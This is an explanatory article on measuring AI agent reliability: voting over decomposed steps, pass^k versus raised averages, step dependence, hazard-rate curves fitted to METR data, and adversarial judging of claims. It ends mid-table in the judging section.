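The success rate of a task with s steps is the probability that voting gets a single step right, raised to the power s. For p = 0.999 and 1,048,575 steps, a lead of two votes gives a success rate of 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of s, and each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes for a lead of k, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. At p = 0.5, voting against a single alternative is right 50% of the time for any k, so it doesn't improve accuracy.

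Splitting the task into single moves keeps this cost down. If one call had to produce 100 moves, it would often get at least one wrong, so votes would rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. It completed all the moves without an error.

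The errors also appear not to have been fully independent. In an earlier test on 10,000 random positions, the model got no position wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full task, however, one step needed 18 votes, and the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, at least before the system discarded suspicious answers.

The puzzle was favourable in other ways. The strategy was in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were nearly uniform in difficulty, and every position had one correct answer that votes could match exactly. Because Meyerson and colleagues knew these answers, they could measure p easily and choose k before starting. The experiment is good evidence that voting can control small, mostly independent errors over a very long task, but much weaker evidence about work in which the agent must find the plan or some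 steps are hard. In a smaller experiment, the system also had to devise the decomposition, and it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly at the largest k tested.

### A less regular puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces must swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. It again put the strategy in the prompt, made one call per move and required a lead of three votes. The model o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 143 moves, 16% of those with 168 and none of those with 195.

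The failures came from a few hard steps. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping it was near zero for most steps but above 50% for some, where the model typically lost count of a long row of identical pieces. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on such a step and one wrong answer gets the rest, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead only 2%. On these hard steps a new random seed tends to produce the same mistake, whereas *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes another system that splits work into small steps and votes on them, assumes that calls with different seeds fail independently.

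When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé changed the question. The model then predicted eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system voted on the next move these predictions implied. The model sometimes got a step right within a longer sequence even if it usually got that step wrong on its own. With this method o4-mini solved 100%, 56% and 76% of runs at the three lengths, using four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. The hard steps also differed between models, so combining votes from several models might help here, although it did not help on the questions about Colombian law.

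## Averages over tasks of unequal difficulty

Most benchmarks report a single average pass rate. Evaluators commonly make the mistake of raising that average to the eighth power to estimate how often an agent would pass the same task eight times in a row. Because tasks differ in difficulty, this makes agents look much less reliable than they are.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent passes the first in 90% of runs and the second in 10%. It passes the first task eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43.0%, and almost never does so on the second. The benchmark's pass^8 is the average of these two results, 21.5%. Raising the average pass rate, 50%, to the eighth power would wrongly give 0.4%.

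The calculation is wrong because a pass is evidence that the task is easy. If the evaluator picks one of the two tasks at random and the agent passes it, there is a 90% chance that she picked the easy one. The next run of that task passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, not 50%.

Raising the average to the eighth power gives the probability that all eight runs pass if the evaluator picks a new task at random before every run, which here is 0.5^8. A shop can therefore use the average to work out the chance that eight unrelated customers will all get what they asked for, but not the chance that one particular request will go right every time.

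### Jensen's inequality

If task i has pass rate qᵢ, the benchmark's pass^k is the average of qᵢ^k over the tasks. Jensen's inequality, which applies to curves that bend upwards, implies that this average is at least m^k, where m is the average of the qᵢ.

The proof is short. The curve x^k bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

qᵢ^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (qᵢ − m)

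Averaging both sides over the tasks leaves only m^k on the right, because the differences qᵢ − m average to zero. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same pass rate. For k = 2, the gap equals the variance of the pass rates, which is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 in the two-task benchmark.

Pass^k also can't exceed m, because qᵢ^k can't exceed qᵢ. An agent with an average of 61% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.9%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 61%, if it always passes some tasks and never passes the others. With an average of 99%, the range narrows to 92.3% to 99%.

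For pass@k the error has the opposite sign, because the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k bends downwards. Using the average in the two-task benchmark gives a pass@8 of 99.6%, when the true figure is 78.5%. Eight runs of the easy task almost always include a pass, but eight runs of the hard one include a pass only 57% of the time. (Unequal steps within one task lower its pass rate, because there the rates are multiplied together, not averaged.)

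### How much the spread matters

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how pass rates vary between tasks. It covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), and the mean is a/(a + b). If a and b are large, most tasks have pass rates near the mean. If both equal 1, all pass rates are equally common. If both are below 1, pass rates near 0 and 1 are the most common.

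Under this distribution,

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next run passes, given that all earlier runs of that task passed. The factors rise towards 1 because a task with many passes in a row is probably easy.

All the benchmarks in this table have an average pass rate of 60%.

| Pass rates of the tasks | pass^8 | pass@8 |
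|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| Beta(6, 4), mostly near 60% | 5.3% | 99.3% |
| Beta(1.2, 0.8), spread over the whole range | 18.6% | 93.8% |
| Beta(0.6, 0.4), most often near 0 or 100% | 28.8% | 87.2% |
| 100% on three tasks in five, 0% on the rest | 60.0% | 60.0% |

### Estimating pass^k

The usual estimator for pass^k, from Yao and colleagues, resembles the one for pass@k. If c of the n runs of a task pass, the estimate is

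C(c, k)/C(n, k)

This estimator is the share of all sets of k runs that contain only passes, and it is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator. The evaluator applies it to each task separately and then averages the results.

Suppose an agent passes one task in all five of its runs and another in three of five, and the evaluator wants pass^3. Five runs contain ten possible sets of three. All ten sets consist entirely of passes for the first task, but only one does for the second, so the estimates are 10/10 and 1/10. The benchmark estimate is their mean, 55%. Pooling the runs (8 passes out of 10) and cubing 0.8 would repeat the original mistake and give 51.2%.

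The estimator needs at least k runs per task, since with fewer there are no sets of k runs to count. No unbiased estimator can use fewer, because the expected value of any statistic based on n runs of a task is a polynomial in q of degree at most n, which can't equal q^k for every q when k is larger than n. An evaluator who runs each task once can estimate the average pass rate, but not how often the same task would pass repeatedly.

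Another estimator is (c/n)^k, but it is too high on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. The observed rate c/n varies around q, and raising it to the kth power adds more to the estimate when c/n is above q than it takes away when c/n is the same distance below. For a task with a true pass rate of 90%, for example, pass^20 is 12.2%, but with 20 runs the average of (c/20)^20 is 26.2%.

### τ-bench in 2024

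Yao and colleagues applied pass^k to 115 customer-service tasks from an online shop. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, passed 61.2% of its runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%. They rightly presented this as a sign that agents were inconsistent. Yet if all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

A beta distribution with a = 0.85 and b = 0.55 reproduces both results, with a mean of 60.7% and a pass^8 of 24.4%. The chance that a task passes its next run rises from 60.7% before any runs to 77.1% after one pass and 93.5% after seven straight passes. As a result, pass^k falls slowly for larger k. Going from 8 to 16 runs would lower it from 24.4% to 17.0%, whereas raising the average pass rate to the 16th power would give 0.04%.

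Because both parameters are below 1, pass rates near 0 and 100% are the most common under this distribution. Even so, about two thirds of tasks would have a pass rate between 10% and 90%, with about 25% of tasks above that range and about 8% below it.

The good fit is weak evidence for this shape, because two parameters can usually match two numbers. A benchmark in which the agent always passes 24% of tasks, and passes each of the others 48.7% of the time, would have nearly the same average and pass^8, but its pass@8 would be 99.6%, compared with 91.1% for the beta distribution. Yao and colleagues measured the pass rate of each shop task directly for another model, GPT-4 Turbo, with at least 40 runs per task, and found a wide range of difficulty.

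Some of this range comes from the product rule. GPT-4o did worse on tasks that required more changes to the database, and such tasks would be harder even if every change were equally likely to succeed.

### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

More recent results come from ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The tasks take 1 to 19 actions, so the product rule again makes some harder than others. Difficulty also varies by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of runs on retail tasks but 8.3% on car insurance tasks.

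Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports that GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of its runs and passed 128 tasks (25.25%) in all 20 runs. Raising the average pass rate to the 20th power predicts 0.02%, or about a tenth of one task.

For the same model, *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives a pass^20 of 30.62%. The difference comes from the estimator. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimator counts only tasks that passed every time, so a task with 19 passes scores zero. The paper uses (c/n)^k instead, because the unbiased estimator gives so many zeros on hard tasks that it barely separates the models. The 17.60% quoted earlier for Kimi-K3 is also a (c/n)^k estimate, while the model passed 68 tasks, or 13.4%, in all 20 runs. For Claude Opus 5, however, the paper's 47.53% is exactly 241 of 507 tasks, so the paper seems to mix the two methods. It is therefore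 safer to compare the number of tasks each model passed in all 20 runs.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every trial and more than twice as many that it failed on every trial. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. A company that can restrict an agent to the tasks it handles reliably would prefer GPT-6 Astra to Kimi-K3, but one that can check each result and retry might prefer Kimi-K3.

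These counts also allow a better test of the beta distribution. With a = 0.65 and b = 0.35, it matches GPT-5.4's average pass rate and the share of tasks the model passed every time. It predicts about 28 tasks that the model would never pass, but there were 45, so the distribution describes the easy tasks better than the ones the model never passed.

### Measuring consistency separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should report consistency alongside accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Where possible, they set temperature to zero to reduce the randomness in how a model picks its words. Even so, most models were only modestly consistent between runs. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability,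 which includes consistency, improved little.

Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of (2qᵢ − 1)², with the observed pass rate in place of qᵢ. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. Multiplying out the square gives

consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

The measure therefore uses the same information as pass^k for k = 2. With only five runs it comes out too high. An agent that passes every task half the time should score 0, but on average it scores 0.2.

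Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is redundant only near perfect accuracy, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be consistent. The limits on pass^8 above support this, since pass^8 can vary far more at an average of 61% than at 99%.

On the paper's results website, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with an accuracy of 59.2% and a consistency of 0.65 on the 26 airline tasks, and another with 56.2% and 0.35. All the consistency scores there are multiples of 1/26, so they appear to be the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, a simpler measure than the paper's formula. If so, the first agent's runs all agreed on 17 tasks and the second's on 9.

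The consistency formula counts reliable failure as much as reliable success, so an agent that passes each task 5% of the time scores 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail more tasks every time.

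### Faulty tasks look like hard ones

If the answer key is wrong, a correct agent fails every run, and the task looks impossibly hard. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy did not allow. Other tasks were ambiguous or depended on dates that had already passed.

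Suppose an agent passes each of the 26 sound tasks 80% of the time and never passes the other 24. Its average pass rate over all 50 tasks is 41.6%, and its pass^8 is 8.7%, about 100 times the eighth power of that average. An evaluator would conclude from that gap that the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the sound ones were all equally hard. On the sound tasks alone, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

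In practice, agents sometimes pass faulty tasks. The most accurate agent on the full set passed 58.8% of its runs, equivalent to passing 29.4 tasks every time. Since only 26 tasks are sound, it must have passed some runs of the faulty ones. An agent may pass an ambiguous task when it happens to choose the reading that the grader accepts, which makes the agent look inconsistent.

When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly across their agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. A task that always fails because of a wrong answer key gets a perfect consistency score, so removing it can lower an agent's average consistency.

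Technical failures also lower pass^k, which makes an agent look less consistent than it is. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a run as failed if the connection to the model breaks down or the test crashes. If this happened in 1% of runs, an agent that otherwise never failed would have only an 82% chance of passing all 20 runs of a task.

Careful checking catches some faults in tasks, but not all. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times and examined by hand the tasks with very low pass rates. When they later reviewed 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they still traced four to errors or ambiguities in the instructions.

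Comparing models helps to separate faulty tasks from hard ones, because a task that any model has passed can't be completely broken, unless the grader made a mistake. On ThinkingBox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 of the 507 tasks, but Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 can be passed. Any task that no model passed must be among Kimi-K3's 31, so a reviewer looking for broken answer keys should start with those.

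## Whether the steps of one run fail independently

The steps of a single run are rarely independent, but the multiplication rule still gives the pass rate exactly. Call the probability of failing at a step, given that no earlier step has failed, the *hazard* at that step, and write it as h. For a task that requires every step,

q = (1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − hN)

In *Sanzaru*, for example, the success rate was 79% for one cut and 52% for five. If the first of five cuts is as hard as a single cut, the teams that made it went on to make the other four 66% of the time (52/79), or about 90% per cut. The chance of failing at a cut after making all the earlier ones therefore fell from 21% at the first cut to about 10% at each of the others.

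Evaluators who use p^N instead usually estimate p from short tasks or by averaging over all the steps of many runs, and neither estimate necessarily equals 1 − h.

### Two steps

Score each step 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance of two such scores is the probability that both steps succeed minus p1 × p2, and their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives the formula that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, apply to agents:

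P(both succeed) = p1p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

If both steps succeed 80% of the time and the correlation ρ between their outcomes is 0.3, the pass rate is 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 68.8%, compared with 64% under independence. The second step succeeds in 86% of the runs where the first succeeded and in 56% of the runs where it failed. The 56% doesn't affect the pass rate, because those runs have already failed.

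The pass rate can't exceed the lower of the two success rates or fall below p1 + p2 − 1, so here it must lie between 60% and 80%. The range is wider when p is near 0.5. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both succeed on heads, the pass rate is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0%. In both cases each step succeeds half the time, so the product of the two rates is 25%.

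Steps can be negatively dependent when they compete for a limited resource. An agent that books an expensive flight has completed that step but may have left too little money for the hotel. Lin and colleagues point out that an evaluator could instead count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. A flight that left too little money for the hotel would then count as a failure. However, it is hard to tell in the middle of a run whether success is still possible.

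### Why a small correlation matters in a long run

With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the pass rate. Suppose two steps each succeed with probability 50%, independently of each other, and a third succeeds only if the first two had the same outcome. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, yet all three succeed 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. If the third step instead succeeds only when the first two had different outcomes, the pass rate is zero.

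What matters is how each step relates to the whole run before it. Let R be the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and let ρ now be the correlation between that event and success at the next step. Lin and colleagues show that the next step's success rate in runs without an earlier failure exceeds its overall rate, p, by

ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as R falls, so the same correlation has a larger effect late in a run. If each step has an overall success rate of 0.9 and ρ is 0.1 throughout, the success rate among runs with no earlier failure is 91% at the second step and 95% at the 20th. The pass rate for 20 steps is about 24%, roughly twice the 12.2% that p^N gives.

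The steps of the four-result task would probably be positively dependent, because a good early understanding of the program should help the agent with every bug in that run. Suppose p varies between runs according to a beta distribution with a mean of 0.5, and any two attempts in a run have a correlation of 0.3. The agent then passes 18.6% of runs, compared with 6.25% if the attempts were independent.

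Few studies measure this dependence directly. Lin and colleagues tested chains of linked questions under four conditions and found a small positive correlation between errors in one condition. Most other evidence comes from comparing pass rates on long tasks with rates predicted from short ones.

### APIFlow-Bench: chains that pass more often than predicted

For their benchmark, Wan and colleagues generated simulated web services, which they call worlds, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. They tested each model on the subtasks separately and on chains that run from the start of the storyline to a chosen subtask. For each model and world, they multiplied the success rates on the separate subtasks and compared the product with the success rate on the chain.

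For chains of two subtasks, the prediction was 84.4% and the result was 84.3%, although large errors in individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%. These figures cover nine worlds and exclude two in which no model passed the 20-step chain.

For GPT-5.5, the paper compares a prediction of about 35% with a result of 72.7%, but that result includes the two worlds that no model passed. GPT-5.5's pass rate on the other nine was 88.9%.

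Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the later part as well, so the steps are positively dependent. The second is that a chain's grade depends only on the final subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks use, so a model can skip some of the work. Half of the successful runs on 20-step chains used 14 calls or fewer, which is less than one per subtask.

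The paper doesn't separate the two effects, and the second could explain the whole gap. The prediction of 41.4% corresponds to an average success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. At that rate, about seven independent subtasks would give a pass rate of 74.4%. Multiplying 20 success rates is therefore the wrong calculation for these chains, but the steps a model actually has to complete may still be independent.

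Failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds, which accounted for 169 of the 219 failures in the 19 models' 855 runs. On the other seven worlds, the models passed about 92% of 20-step chains, nearly the same as their 92.9% pass rate on single subtasks. In the two difficult worlds, nearly all the failing runs brought the simulated service to the correct final state but then submitted an answer that the grader rejected, so the risk of failure was concentrated at one point rather than spread evenly over the 20 steps.

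Repeated runs on the benchmark show a similar pattern. Across all 467 tasks, the 19 models passed between 85.4% and 92.3% of tasks at least once in five runs, but between 42.2% and 86.1% in all five. No model passed more than 89.0% of its runs on average, so if runs were independent and every task had the same pass rate, no model would be expected to pass more than 0.89^5, or 56%, of tasks in all five. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the gap between 56% and 86.1%.

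### *Beyond pass@1*: chains that seem to pass less often

Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 (medium), 30 to 120 (long) or more than 120 (very long). Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of its runs on short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a pass rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model passed only 22.2% of its runs on long tasks.

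The comparison depends on the exponent of four. Human time would give an exponent of at least six, because a long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one. With an exponent of six, the predicted rate is 0.758^6, or 19.0%, which is below the observed rate. Counting the agent's steps supports an exponent of about four for software tasks, since the paper's short example takes 4 to 6 steps and its long one takes 15 to 25. The exponent would be smaller for some document tasks, because they take a person 45 to 60 minutes but need only 4 to 8 calls from an agent, while a short document task needs 3 to 5.

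Even with an exponent of four, Qwen3 30B is an exception. Applying the same calculation to the paper's other results gives this comparison:

| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
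| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. For medium tasks, an exponent of two gives predictions that are too high for six models and too low for four. Six models passed very long tasks more often than long ones, which can't happen if very long tasks differ only in having more steps of the same kind. Duration seems too loose a measure of the number of steps for this test.

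Khanal and colleagues attribute the low results to positive correlation between errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Agents may well behave this way, but positive correlation can't explain a pass rate below the product. In the example with two steps at 80% and a correlation of 0.3, the true pass rate is 68.8%, but the upper limit they derive in an appendix would be 63.9%. They correctly note that correlation makes the number of failures vary more from run to run. However, for a given average number of failures, that means more failures in some runs and more runs with none.

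They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. Very long tasks therefore seem to be harder from the start, rather than made harder by what happened in earlier subtasks, although their first subtask may itself take more steps.

### Falling accuracy within a run

A better test would follow the agent through each run. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* for nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, with 10,664 runs in total. In one task the model keeps track of account balances, and in another it follows a hidden chain of links, each of which appears only after the model has inspected the previous one. A program checked the answers exactly.

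Mittal tested whether pass rates fall geometrically (like p^N), drop suddenly at some length, or decline in a straight line as tasks get longer. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the risk of failure at each step rises during a run.

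The accuracy figures alone don't support that conclusion, because they include steps taken after a first error. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of making its first error at each step it reaches without one, and gets every step after that error wrong. In a run of 30 steps, its average accuracy falls from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so at least part of the measured decline must come from steps that followed an earlier error.

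The hidden-chain task provides better evidence of a rising hazard, at least for the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B passed every run with 2 or 4 steps, 87% of those with 8 and 13% of those with 16. With a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the pass rate, so 87% at 8 steps implies 76% at 16. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, below the 45% that squaring gives. These rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, passed 7% of runs with 4 steps and 33% of those with 16, which shows how noisy samples this small can be.

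Mittal also shortened the history that the models could see, to test whether the growing text was the cause. Pass rates then fell faster as tasks got longer, which suggests that the models needed their earlier work.

The paper's projections to other benchmarks are unreliable. From an average success rate of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects a 42% pass rate on an eight-step task, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Mittal also tested older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the decline may differ for current agents.

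### Half-lives

The best-known discussion of hazard in AI agents concerns data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Minutes then take the place of steps in p^N. If T is the 50% horizon, the pass rate on a task of length t is

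0.5^(t/T)

The horizon T is thus a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The agent succeeds half of the time on a task of length T and a quarter of the time on a task twice as long. It should succeed 80% of the time on a task of length 0.32T, since ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, where the half-life model predicts 19. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, and took the overall fit as suggestive evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

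People did not follow the same curve. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.5^8, or 0.4%, of the 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. Ord gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the rate each time the length doubles, whereas his model squares the rate. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve combines results from people of different ability.

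### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter, κ, to let the hazard change with length. In terms of the 50% horizon, the pass rate becomes

0.5^((t/T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as t grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard per minute falls by 24% each time the length doubles.

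The choice of κ matters most far from the 50% horizon:

| Length of task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Half of T | 70.7% | 63.3% | 58.5% |
| T | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Twice T | 25.0% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Eight times T | 0.4% | 8.9% | 22.4% |

The last figure for κ = 0.37 fits the human results at 12 hours.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably does decline. He was persuaded by the finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. His constant-hazard model is therefore too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

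The data are much less informative about high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. METR uses a third curve, the logistic, in which the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves each fitted better for seven models. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of that under the logistic. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks to tell the two curves apart at that level of difficulty.

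### What METR's own checks add

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the results on that family. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic ones did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models did best, so differences between models in how quickly success falls off may be mostly noise.

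Reasonable alternatives to the curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

Two METR findings give reason to doubt that κ measures a real decline in hazard. First, models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Second, when METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to all successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve was much steeper without the failures on short tasks. An agent with a constant hazard that also misreads the instructions in 2% of runs, regardless of task length, would therefore seem to have a declining hazard.

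The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size flatten the curve, which lowers κ in a Weibull fit.

### How hazard can fall overall while rising in every run

Hamilton concludes from κ that models "get better over time" during a task. The data can't establish this, because METR records only whether a run succeeded, not when it failed. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, and tasks also differ in how hard each minute of work is. Ord had already noted in 2025 that combining tasks with different constant hazards produces a declining hazard for the whole set.

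The overall hazard can fall even if the hazard within every run rises. Suppose half of all runs are on easy tasks, where the hazard starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per step, and half are on hard tasks, where it starts at 40% and rises by five points per step.

| Step | Hazard, easy tasks | Hazard, hard tasks | Hard tasks among remaining runs | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
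| 1 | 1% | 40% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 45% | 38% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% | 25% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 4% | 55% | 15% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 8% | 9.2% |

Runs on hard tasks fail early, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks. If the pattern continues, the overall hazard keeps falling until the seventh step and then starts to rise, because almost no runs on hard tasks are left.

Mittal's and Hamilton's results are therefore compatible. An agent can become less reliable as a run goes on, as the hidden-chain results suggest, even while the hazard across a varied set of tasks declines.

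The overall curve is still useful for predicting how often an agent will pass a new task from the same set, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent that has worked on one task for an hour without a mistake is now less likely to make one than when it began.

### When p^N is too low, too high or about right

The answer depends largely on how the evaluator measured p. The worst choice is to average over all steps, including those after a first error. For the agent with a constant hazard of 5% that gets everything wrong after an error, this average over 30 steps is 0.50. Raising it to the 30th power gives a predicted pass rate of less than one in a billion, but the agent passes 21% of runs. Similarly, a tendency to repeat errors, like the one Sinha and colleagues found when they put wrong answers into a model's record, lowers the measured p but not the pass rate if the first error is already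 fatal.

If p comes from short or separate tasks, p^N underestimates the pass rate of an N-step run when early success makes later steps easier, as in *Sanzaru*, or when the grader doesn't require every step, as in *APIFlow-Bench*. It overestimates the pass rate when the agent gets worse as the run goes on, as in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, or when steps compete for a limited budget of money, time or text.

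The formula should be about right when the steps are alike and the agent starts each one fresh with complete instructions, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. It is also adequate for very short tasks whose steps depend only weakly on each other. With two steps, a correlation of 0.1 changes the pass rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

An evaluator who can score individual steps can estimate the hazard at each step by dividing the number of runs that first fail there by the number that reach it without a failure. The estimates are less precise for later steps, because fewer runs remain.

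## How strict judging reduces claimed results

Suppose the agent in the four-result task ends every run by claiming four valid bugs. With p = 0.5, a judge that makes no mistakes accepts two of the four claims on average and accepts all four in 6.25% of runs. In another 25% of runs it accepts three, and the reward is still 0. An honest agent that submits its best guess at each bug would produce the same results.

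Many evaluators use an *adversarial judge*, which is told to look for reasons to reject a claim. It catches more invalid results but may also reject valid ones, and requiring N acceptances magnifies both kinds of error.

### Reasons to reject a claim

A claim can fail in four ways, and a judge needs a different check for each. It can be false, which the judge can test by, for example, running the input that should crash the program. It can be unsupported, which the judge can find by reading the run's log for signs of the work behind it. It can duplicate another claim from the same run, which the judge can find by comparing the claims. If the task asks for new results, the claim can also be already known, which the judge can find by searching earlier work.

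A claim has to pass all four checks. If it has a 90% chance of passing each one, given that it passed the earlier ones, it has a 65.6% chance of passing all four. The chance that four such claims all pass is only 18.5%, assuming they are independent.

Real checks can be much harsher. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected on a public website. In December 2025, the researchers gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, 700 problems listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

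| Requirement | Answers left | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by mathematicians | 200 | 100% |
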